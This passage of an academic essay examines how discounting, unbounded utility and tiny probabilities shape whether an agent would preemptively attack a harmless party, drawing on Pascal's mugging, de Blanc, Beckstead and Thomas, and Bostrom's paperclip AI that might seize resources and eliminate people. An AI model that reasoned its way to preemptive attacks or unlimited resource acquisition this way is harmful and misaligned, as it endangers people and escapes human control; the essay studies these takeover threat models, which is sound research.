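The essay's argument depends on averaging over different levels of risk, and this averaging can also change the form of an agent's discounting. A known, constant hazard acts like geometric discounting, which has a constant factor γ. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that an unknown hazard can produce hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on the future falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

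*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the reasoning. If the hazard is λ per unit of time, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). An agent that does not know λ should weight each possible value by its probability. Suppose those probabilities follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are likelier than high ones. The overall chance of survival is then

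∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is the standard hyperbolic discount function.

If the hazard is known to be one per cent per period, the chance of surviving 1,000 periods is about one in 20,000. If the hazard is unknown but averages one per cent, the chance rises to one in 11, because the hazard might turn out to be very low.

This uncertainty gives the agent more reason to attack. With γ = 0.999 and p = 0.001, removing the threat is worth about 7.5 periods if the background hazard is known to be one per cent. If the agent knows only that the hazard is drawn from Sozou's distribution with a mean of one per cent, removal is worth about 52 periods. Most of the increase comes from the possibility that the surroundings are safer than average, in which case the agent has a long future to protect.

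Someone who discounts hyperbolically might take $100 today over $110 in a year but prefer $110 in eleven years to $100 in ten. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows that such a person's preferences need not reverse as the dates approach if the impatience comes from an uncertain hazard, although many researchers infer that they will. An agent that is still alive after a long time has learned that its hazard is probably low. If its initial estimate averaged one per cent, surviving 900 periods lowers that estimate to 0.1 per cent. This updating keeps the agent's later choices in line with its earlier plans.

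The experiments that Halevy knew of questioned people at only one point in time, so they could not show whether anyone would abandon a plan. Their results could come from people who change their minds or from people who doubt that a promised reward will arrive.

### Agents that put off an attack, and agents that grow into one

An agent whose hyperbolic discounting is a basic preference, and not the result of an uncertain hazard, doesn't adjust in this way. It can keep planning an attack forever without carrying it out. Suppose an attack costs 10 units and, starting one period later, reduces the agent's expected losses by 7 units per period. The agent divides the value of anything d periods away by 1 + d, so a reward counts half as much if it comes next period and a third as much if it comes in two periods.

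Delaying the attack from now until the next period halves the weight of its cost, which saves 5 units. The agent also loses the first 7 units of benefit, but these count for only 3.5 at half weight, so it prefers to wait. Delaying a second period would save only 1.67 units and lose 2.33, so the agent plans to attack next period. When that period comes, it faces the same choice and delays again.

An agent that discounts geometrically would never get stuck like this. It would attack at once if γ were above about 0.59, and would never plan to attack if γ were lower.

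Power discounting gives a reward the weight 1/t^β, where t is the agent's age when the reward arrives and β is greater than one. An agent aged 10 gives a reward ten years away much less weight than an immediate one, but an agent aged 1,000 weights the two almost equally.

| Form of discounting | Weight of a reward | Effective horizon | Does the agent keep to its plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^d, for delay d | Constant | Yes |
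| Hyperbolic, as a basic preference | 1/(1 + κd)^β, for delay d | Does not change with age | Not always |
| Power | 1/t^β, for age t | Grows with age | Yes |

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested all three forms of discounting on a simulated agent. The agent had an exact model of its world, so only its discounting could make it short-sighted. It still had to estimate the best plan by sampling possible futures. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps to reach and gave nothing on the way. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned a total of 792, and always working for the large one earned 33,000.

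With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and always pursued the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 its choice varied, probably because the two plans were so close in value that its sampling could not reliably tell which was better. At every setting, it kept to the plan from its previous step.

The hyperbolic agent procrastinated at one of the settings tested, κ = 1.8. At each of the 200 steps, it planned to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one. It never set off, and it earned 792. At the other settings it kept to its plans, so hyperbolic discounting made procrastination possible but not common.

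The power-discounting agent, with β = 1.01, took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then pursued the large reward occasionally, then more and more often, and finally all the time. It earned 15,412 in total. Its behaviour changed a great deal as it aged, but Lamont and colleagues found no step at which it abandoned its plan.

These simulations contained only rewards, so applying their results to threats is an inference, but the removal value supports it. For an agent that weights rewards by 1/t² and has a neighbour with a one-in-a-million hazard, removing the neighbour is worth about 6 periods of reward at age 1,000 periods and about 400 at age 10,000. If attacking means losing 50 periods of reward, the agent would do better never to attack than to attack at the younger age, but it would gain by attacking at the older age. This can happen even if the neighbour has not become more dangerous.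 The attack would not be a change of mind either, because an agent that keeps to its plans could have intended it from the start. A long record of leaving a neighbour alone is therefore weak evidence that such an agent will continue to do so.

### Choosing a horizon, or doing without one

Hutter asks how to justify choosing one discount factor over another for a general-purpose agent that must cope with any environment. A fixed lifetime sets an arbitrary limit on how far ahead the agent looks. Geometric discounting removes that limit but introduces another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ).

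Power discounting avoids a fixed time scale by making the horizon proportional to the agent's age. Hutter finds this natural for people, who seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived, but unsatisfying in theory because it still limits the agent's foresight from the outset. He prefers a "universal" discount that gives cycle k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the number k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any function a computer could calculate.

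An agent that doesn't discount may also keep putting off its reward. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after working for √l days in a row. If it will live for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it will live for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer its life, the longer it should work before resting, so an agent that lives for ever may never take a holiday and would then earn nothing, the worst possible result.

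Maximising the average reward per cycle over an infinite life does not solve the problem, because what the agent does in a finite stretch of time has no effect on the average. Wasting the first million cycles may not lower the average at all.

A threat of ruin is an exception, because ruin permanently lowers the agent's long-run average. If the neighbour is the only danger and the agent leaves it alone, the neighbour will eventually destroy the agent, and the agent's average will be zero. An agent that maximised its average would therefore accept any finite loss to remove the neighbour. But if it also faced even a tiny hazard that it could not remove, its average would be zero whether or not it attacked, so it would have no reason to attack.

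## Tiny probabilities of enormous loss: Pascal's mugging

Most parties that an agent might fear will almost certainly never harm it, unlike the one-in-a-million neighbour, which will strike sooner or later. But expected-value reasoning can favour destroying even a party that looks harmless if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers discuss this problem through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

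### A threat and a promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is paid five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The fourth arrow makes the number larger still, beyond comparison with any physical quantity.

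The mugger's story is absurdly unlikely, but the number of victims is large enough to outweigh that. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each bit added to the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its initial probability. The program's running time and memory use don't affect that probability. Ten more bits cut the probability about a thousandfold, but a few more bits can raise the number of victims by far more than that. The expected number of deaths therefore stays enormous, and five dollars is a small price for reducing it.

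The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal at first answers, sensibly, that he sees perhaps one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times his money, but a much smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. If his probability of being repaid always fell at least as fast as the promised sum rose, no promise would be large enough to tempt him.

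The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because this probability stays the same however much the mugger promises, he can promise enough to make the trade worthwhile. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

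Bostrom gives Pascal views that make paying the mugger the right choice for an expected-value maximiser. Pascal's utility has no upper limit, he counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and he rejects both risk aversion and discounting over time. The mugger also insists that his powers are finite, so Pascal cannot blame the result on the paradoxes of infinity.

A reply that works against a threat may not work against a promise. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent can defeat Yudkowsky's mugger by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. That policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward instead of making a threat.

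### From paying to attacking

Nor would it help an agent that is deciding whether to attack someone who has made no threat. Suppose a group of islanders has no weapons and no known quarrel with the agent. Let ε be the probability that they will ever become dangerous, S the loss if they do, and C the cost of destroying them now. If an attack is sure to remove the danger and has no other effects, it has a positive expected value whenever

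εS > C.

With the numbers from Bostrom's dialogue, ε is one in 10 quadrillion and S is 1,000 quadrillion periods of reward. The agent would then give up to 100 periods of reward to destroy the islanders.

Evidence that the islanders are peaceful might not save them. If a thorough search of the islands cut ε a thousandfold, the expected loss would fall from 100 periods to a tenth of a period. But the agent could consider a disaster a thousand times worse. Such a disaster is always conceivable if the agent's utility has no upper limit, so the search protects the islanders only if the agent thinks the worse disaster is correspondingly less likely. The same reasoning would apply to every other group the agent knew of.

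In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, and on the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it, instead of on magic. For a patient agent, a very long future is a large enough stake by itself, so any party that could conceivably cut it short is a potential target.

### When expected values fail to converge

Pascal got into trouble by naming one probability for every promise. An agent could try to avoid this by assigning lower probabilities to larger stakes, but Peter de Blanc, a mathematician, showed that some agents cannot lower them fast enough. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that chooses an input to an unknown environment and receives a number in return. The proof makes three assumptions:

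- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed, meaning every rule that a computer program could follow.
- Some computable formula gives a positive lower limit for each of those probabilities. For example, the hypothesis computed by the nth program might always have a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

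The expected utility of an untried action is then a sum over infinitely many hypotheses, and de Blanc proves that this sum does not converge.

The proof defines B(n) as the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on the input in question. B grows so fast that it exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new maximum, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with all the agent's observations and then produces a utility at least as large, in absolute value, as that program's output. The hypothesis may be very improbable, but the second assumption sets a computable lower bound on its probability. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Each time it does, utility multiplied by probability is at least one in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

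A simpler example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one eighth, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total has no limit. De Blanc's agent has a worse problem because its expected-value sum can include enormous losses as well as enormous gains.

A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded above in a way a computer could detect, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

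This result undermines both the case for attacking the islanders and the case for leaving them alone. Both policies have undefined expected utility, so the agent cannot rank them. It can get an answer by considering only a limited number of hypotheses, but adding one more may reverse that answer.

De Blanc suggests several remedies. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer could calculate. The 2009 proof also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than about the family. The proof therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, though de Blanc thinks a similar argument might. The simplest remedy is to put an upper and lower limit on utility.

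Some theorists keep unbounded utility and look for other ways to compare actions. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, to give many such gambles precise infinite values. A chance p of playing the St Petersburg gamble is then worth p times the value of playing it for certain. This makes it possible to rank gambles that the usual method treats as equal. But even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of playing would have infinite value, so it would outweigh any finite loss.

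### The probability floor set by discounting

Discounting over time can provide the limit that de Blanc's agent lacks. If the reward in each period is never below zero or above R, the agent's whole future is worth at most R/(1 − γ). That is the most any threat can take from it, so a precaution with cost C is not worth taking against a threat whose probability is below

C(1 − γ)/R.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible stake (in units of R) | Floor if the precaution costs R | Floor if it costs 50R |
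|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.999999 | 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.999999999 | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 million |

The floor is inversely proportional to the horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 can ignore the islanders unless they have at least a one per cent chance of ever becoming dangerous, even if destroying them would mean giving up only one period's reward. An agent with γ = 0.999999 has to consider chances ten thousand times smaller. If enemies could also make the agent suffer, reducing its reward to −R, the largest possible loss doubles and the floor halves.

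Even very slight discounting would have led Bostrom's Pascal to refuse the mugger, provided that his extra happy days arrived one at a time. If his effective horizon is shorter than 10 quadrillion days, or about 27 trillion years, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of an endless series of happy days is worth less to him than the one day he gives up.

The mugger could avoid this by offering to deliver all the happiness tomorrow. With γ = 0.99 per day, waiting one day reduces its value by only one per cent. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill everyone at once, so discounting barely reduces that threat either. The limit on reward per period protects the agent, and discounting only stops many limited rewards from adding up to an unlimited total. An agent rewarded for the number of lives saved, with no maximum, lacks such a limit, though one rewarded for its own comfort may have it.

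Growing rewards also lower the floor. If rewards rise by 2 per cent per period and γ is 0.99, each later period is worth more than the one before, even after discounting, so the total is infinite and there is no floor. Slower growth leaves a finite total. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that the speed of light would limit an agent spreading through space to polynomial growth in its resources, which constant discounting eventually outpaces. If reward grew with the square of time, for example, the total at γ = 0.99 would be about two million times the first period's reward. It could then be worth giving up one such reward to guard against a threat with a probability of one in two million, compared with one in a hundred if rewards stayed constant.

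Bostrom adds that such an agent would not stop expanding after some date, because discounting shrinks a distant project's present costs and benefits by the same factor. The same applies to precautions. An agent that discounts may care little today about an attack it will make in a million periods, but it will then find that attack as attractive as an identical one today.

### Goals an agent can never be sure it has reached

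This reasoning can also apply to an agent with a modest goal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an AI system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Counting again has a higher expected utility than stopping, so it counts again, and it may go on to build ever more equipment to reduce the remaining doubt.

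The system in this example does not have a vast amount at stake. Suppose its utility is one if it has made the right number of paperclips and zero otherwise, and it sees a one-in-a-million chance that the number is wrong. A recount that would find and correct half of the possible mistakes adds only one two-millionth to its expected utility, but the system still prefers to recount because stopping adds nothing. Limiting the agent's utility therefore does not solve this problem. Here C is zero, so the probability floor is also zero for any agent that cares at all about the future.

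This argument depends on C staying at zero. In his 2012 article, which uses a target of 32 paperclips, Bostrom says the agent would continue only if it had no better use for its effort and faced no relevant cost. If each recount had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging a paperclip beyond repair, the agent in the example above would do better to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that short time horizons should also make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable.

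Bostrom concludes that an agent with such a goal would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats, which might include people. But a superintelligent system might be able to recount its paperclips at almost no risk, while a war against people would normally endanger the paperclips. The argument therefore applies to attack only if the system is so strong that a war would be nearly as safe as a recount.

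### Tiny probabilities on both sides

The calculation for the islanders assumed that the attack had no other effects. In reality an attack also has some tiny chance of causing a vast loss. The islanders may have a powerful ally that nobody knows about, or the fighting may release a disease. Let δ be the probability that attacking brings about a loss of size S that would not otherwise have happened. The expected gain from attacking is then

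(ε − δ)S − C.

If S is large enough, C hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether ε is larger than δ. Making the possible disaster bigger no longer favours attack, because it increases the expected loss whether or not the agent attacks. If the two probabilities are equal, these expected losses cancel out, and C is reason enough not to attack.

Yudkowsky considers a similar reply to Pascal's original wager, in which Pascal argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Critics answer that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and that their infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky objects that finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If they don't, even a tiny difference will decide what the agent does.

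If ε is one in 10 quadrillion and S is 1,000 quadrillion periods, attacking gains an expected 10 periods when δ is a tenth smaller than ε and loses 10 when δ is a tenth larger, before subtracting the direct losses from attacking. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of a thousand, let alone a tenth. The reply therefore shows that attacking isn't automatically justified, but not that peace is better.

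There is still some reason to think δ will often be the larger of the two. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The islanders have said nothing, so the agent has no comparable reason to think that leaving them alone is the dangerous choice. An attack, however, would give them and anyone who learned of it a reason to retaliate. Bostrom also mentions that a superintelligent agent might suspect it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence. Such an agent would have to consider whether the simulator would punish or reward an attack, though it would have little idea which.

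An agent with a probability floor has an easier task, because it can ignore both ε and δ if they are far below the floor and decide based on dangers it may be able to estimate.

### The one percent doctrine

A well-known human example comes from the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book on American counterterrorism. In November 2001, intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to Suskind, who read out the reply in an interview for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a one per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". Suskind comments that this separated analysis from action in American foreign policy.

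The doctrine requires action in some cases where expected-value reasoning does not. If a response would cost a tenth as much as the damage it might prevent, a certainty of that damage would justify it, but a one per cent chance would not. An expected-value maximiser acts on a one per cent chance only if the damage is more than 100 times the cost of preventing it. The damage from a nuclear explosion in a city would easily exceed 100 times the cost of a police investigation, but it might not exceed 100 times the cost of a war.

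According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind's book suggests that Cheney would have applied the same reasoning to the weapons Saddam Hussein might develop. In a review of Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2008), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says he thinks most people who sincerely believed Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance well above one per cent, perhaps at one in five or one in three. He also thinks the war's real purpose was to make an example of a defiant regime. Iraq is therefore a poor example of a government acting on a truly tiny probability, but it does show what people can overlook when they consider only the danger of inaction. The invaders found no such weapons, and Waldron says the results included tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, a civil war and a costly occupation that left the United States unable to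 use force elsewhere.

*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) had made the general point two years earlier. It treats the American strategy of 2002 as a version of the precautionary principle, which in environmental policy allows governments to act against serious dangers before they have proof. The strategy also shifted the burden of proof, requiring Iraq to show that it had no forbidden weapons. Stern and Wiener warn that reducing the chance of missing a real threat raises the chance of fighting a needless war, and that any action against one risk may create others. They propose that officials review the whole range of risks before acting, as American regulators already do for health and environmental rules.

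If a government applied the one percent doctrine consistently, it would also have to treat a one percent chance that war leads to catastrophe as a certainty. It would then expect disaster whether it attacked or not. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this objection to strong forms of precaution in general. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule that forbids risky options forbids all of them.

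## Ways of setting tiny probabilities aside, and what they cost

The probability floor set by discounting falls as the effective horizon grows, so it gives little protection to the neighbours of a very patient agent. To leave the islanders alone, such an agent needs another reason to disregard a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that they will ruin it. It could limit how much any outcome matters, ignore sufficiently small chances, or distrust claims about enormous stakes more than ordinary claims. Each rule would sometimes spare the islanders, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding the problem has drawbacks.

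### The devil's bargains

In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is good for 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, because it multiplies the years by ten and makes them only 0.1 per cent less likely. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its holder almost certainly dies that night.

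Beckstead and Thomas call someone timid if they would refuse one of these exchanges however many years the devil added. Someone who prefers the last ticket to the first is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. The only other choice is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

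The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Unless the person is timid, some prize is always large enough to make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. A finite number of slight reductions can take the chance from certainty to any level above zero, and by transitivity the last ticket is then better than the first.

The same reasoning applies to losses. A 0.999 chance of losing ten periods of reward seems worse than losing one period for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of losing 100 seems worse still. After enough steps, a tiny chance of a vast loss is worse than the certain loss of one period, so the agent should give up one period to avoid it, which is the argument for attacking the islanders. To reject this argument and keep transitivity, the agent must hold that at some step a slightly lower probability makes a far larger loss no worse than the smaller one before it.

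### A ceiling on utility

De Blanc's simplest remedy was to limit utility. Suppose the utility of collecting n periods of reward in total is

n/(n + 1,000).

A thousand periods then have a utility of 0.5 and nine thousand have a utility of 0.9, but no total ever reaches one.

Suppose an agent with this utility expects 1,000 periods of reward. Destroying the islanders would use up 100 of them but might also lead to an enormously long future. An agent that valued every period equally would attack on a one-in-10-quadrillion chance if that future were long enough. With the ceiling, an attack lowers the agent's utility from 0.5 to 0.474 if the long future never comes, and raises it to at most 1 if it does. The agent therefore attacks only if the chance of the long future is above 5 per cent, however long that future might be. Unlike discounting over time, the ceiling works even if the whole gain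 or loss comes at once.

The ceiling protects the islanders much less from an agent that is already close to it. Losing some reward matters little to such an agent, so it will give up a great deal to protect the rest. The table shows how much reward an agent would sacrifice to remove a single one-in-a-million chance of losing everything.

| Periods the agent otherwise expects | Utility with the ceiling | Sacrifice with the ceiling (periods) | Sacrifice if every period counts equally (periods) |
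|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 0.9999 | about 99,000 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 0.999999 | about 500 million | 1,000 |

The last agent would give up half its future to remove a danger that will almost certainly never materialise. Over a million periods, the ceiling on utility also raises the number of periods an agent would give up to remove the neighbour, from about 368,000 to about 847,000. Limiting an agent's utility therefore does not limit the resources it will spend on its safety. The agent would still avoid a dangerous war, since an attack with a two-in-a-million chance of destroying it is worse than a one-in-a-million threat. But like Bostrom's paperclip counter, it would keep spending resources to reduce its last small risks as long as doing so was safe.

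Philosophers usually raise a different objection to the ceiling, that an agent's distance from it can depend on things the agent cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good too. One policy would help everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would help only a few people, and only if the historians are wrong and the past was terrible. Under this approach, the second policy can be better, because if the past was good, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent that cared about happy lives everywhere might defend its own planet less after learning that distant galaxies had flourished.

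A lower limit on utility can have even stranger results. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a coin toss in which a chance of one extra lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives, because those lives would be added to a situation already so bad that they hardly matter. An agent near its lower limit might risk making a disaster far worse for a trivial gain.

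One argument for a ceiling on utility, which Kosonen notes, is that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded. The objections to a ceiling are also weaker for an agent that cares only about its own future. Beckstead and Thomas accept that there might be a limit to the value of extra years in one person's life, though they doubt it, and they find such a limit less plausible for other goods.

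### Ignoring small chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has argued that people ought to do this, and the philosopher Nicholas Smith has argued that it is permissible. In the simplest version, an agent assumes that any outcome whose probability is below some threshold will not happen, and then maximises expected value.

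The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion. With either threshold, the agent leaves the islanders alone, because their one-in-10-quadrillion chance of ruining it is too small to count.

The neighbour is harder to classify because the result depends on how many periods the agent considers together. The hazard is one in a million per period, well below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, but over a million periods it adds up to a 63 per cent chance of ruin. An agent that considers each period separately will leave the neighbour alone and probably be destroyed, whereas one that considers all the periods together will attack unless the drawbacks of attacking are too great. Over 100 periods, the chance of a strike is just under the threshold, so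 an agent that planned in blocks of that length would ignore the danger. Adding one period to each block would raise the chance just above the threshold, and the agent would then take the danger into account.

This grouping problem can arise even within a single decision. Suppose the agent lists the possible results of leaving the neighbour alone: destruction in the first period, destruction in the second, and so on. Each has a probability of at most one in a million, so the agent ignores them all and concludes that it will survive. Kosonen suggests counting outcomes with equal utility as one, but that doesn't help here, because an agent destroyed later has collected more reward and so the utilities differ.

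*Tail discounting*, a version that Beckstead and Thomas formulate but do not endorse, handles this decision better. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except perhaps to break ties. With Buffon's threshold, it would ignore destruction in the first 100 periods but count destruction in all later ones, and so include nearly all of the 63 per cent risk.

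Tail discounting does not help with precautions that last only one period. Suppose the agent could pay a trivial fee each night for a guard to keep the neighbour away until morning. Each night's guard removes only a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, so the agent never hires one, even though it would go to war to remove the same danger permanently. Ignoring small probabilities can therefore make an agent prefer an attack to a milder precaution.

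Groups of agents can make the same mistake. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores their own system's chance, the asteroid hits, even though together they would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then what each ought to do depends on the choices that distant strangers face.

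The agent could similarly treat each night's decision about the guard as part of a series. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value every time if they thought about a long series of decisions. An agent that reasoned this way would hire the guard, but it would also have little reason to ignore small probabilities at all.

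Yoaav Isaacs objects in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that people who ignore small probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. The agent without a guard, for example, saves a trivial fee each night and is almost certainly dead after ten million nights. Barrington adds in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that an agent that assigns a possibility zero probability will refuse every bet on it, however favourable. Kosonen discusses letting the ignored outcomes break ties. The agent would then accept a free guard but still refuse one that cost a penny.

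An agent may also ignore harm that its own attack would cause. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. Similarly, a bombardment that gave each of ten million bystanders a one-in-100,000 chance of dying would kill 100 people on average, but an attacker using Buffon's threshold could ignore every one of those chances. Kosonen concludes that someone who ignores small probabilities cannot assume that an action is good overall just because it looks good for each person separately.

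### War by lottery, and money pumps

Pruss (2023) points out that someone who ignores small probabilities may refuse a terrible deal but accept a small chance of it. Suppose a war has a 99 per cent chance of gaining one period's reward and a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 periods' reward. The expected loss is about 99 periods' reward, so an agent with Buffon's threshold refuses to fight. Now suppose a show of force has a one-in-200 chance of starting that war. The agent ignores the chance of the large loss, which is now one in 20,000, but counts the chance of the gain, which is nearly one in 200, so it makes the show of force.

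A rival could exploit this. Suppose the show of force is under way and the agent will be able to call off the war if it is about to start. The agent knows it would do so, because the large loss would then be too likely to ignore. But for now it values the chance of war, so it will pay a small fee to give up its power to call the war off. It could have kept that chance without paying by deciding not to use the power.

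Philosophers call a series of offers like this a *money pump*, because it leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited this way. They are vulnerable because they violate independence, the axiom that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third.

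Kosonen's thesis considers several ways to avoid the money pump. One is *resolute choice*, which means carrying out a plan even if it later looks worse than the alternative. A resolute agent pays no fee, but if the show of force starts the war, it must fight even though it then expects to lose 99 periods by doing so. Another is to make each choice without considering later ones. Such an agent wouldn't pay to give up its power to stop the war, but it might pay to make the show of force and then call off the war anyway. Kosonen regards the money pump as a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

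A threshold also doesn't limit the stakes of outcomes whose probability is above it. If utility has no ceiling, an agent with Monton's threshold will make any finite sacrifice to avoid a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of a large enough loss. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices of this kind or to circular preferences. Varying the threshold with the context does not solve the problem.

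### Distrusting claims about large stakes

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing what the agent believes rather than how it acts on them. In a world of N people, only a few can determine everyone else's fate, so anyone's initial probability of being one of them should be roughly one in N. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013).

Suppose someone claims that destroying the islanders will save N people. With the penalty, the agent initially expects an attack to save about one person, whether N is a billion or vastly larger. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the expected number to about a thousand. So the case for attacking depends on the evidence about the islanders, and imagining a larger disaster doesn't strengthen it.

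But the penalty can also stop an agent from believing strong evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When his victim doesn't believe him, he tears open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still doesn't believe him, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more evidence than a human brain could ever receive, and a brain malfunction would always be a more likely explanation. By the same reasoning, a physicist would have to reject a simple theory that fits all the data if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. An agent that reasoned this way could never believe in a real threat to that many people.

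Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the evidence can change what the victim does even if it hardly changes what he believes. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest than when he is lying, paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives, so the victim pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this odd and thinks that a person who saw the hole should instead question the reasoning behind the original probability.

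The problem does not arise for stakes that fit within the known universe. If the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and its fate depends on the roughly hundred billion people who have lived so far, the penalty gives anyone about one chance in 10⁶⁸ of being one of those people. But overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain around a million bits per second. An agent that applies the penalty can therefore still believe that humanity's whole future is in danger, and consider a preventive attack for that reason.

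The penalty also isn't enough to make expected values converge, because each of infinitely many possible disasters still contributes about one expected death. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. He offers this combination as his best idea so far but calls the problem "wide-open".

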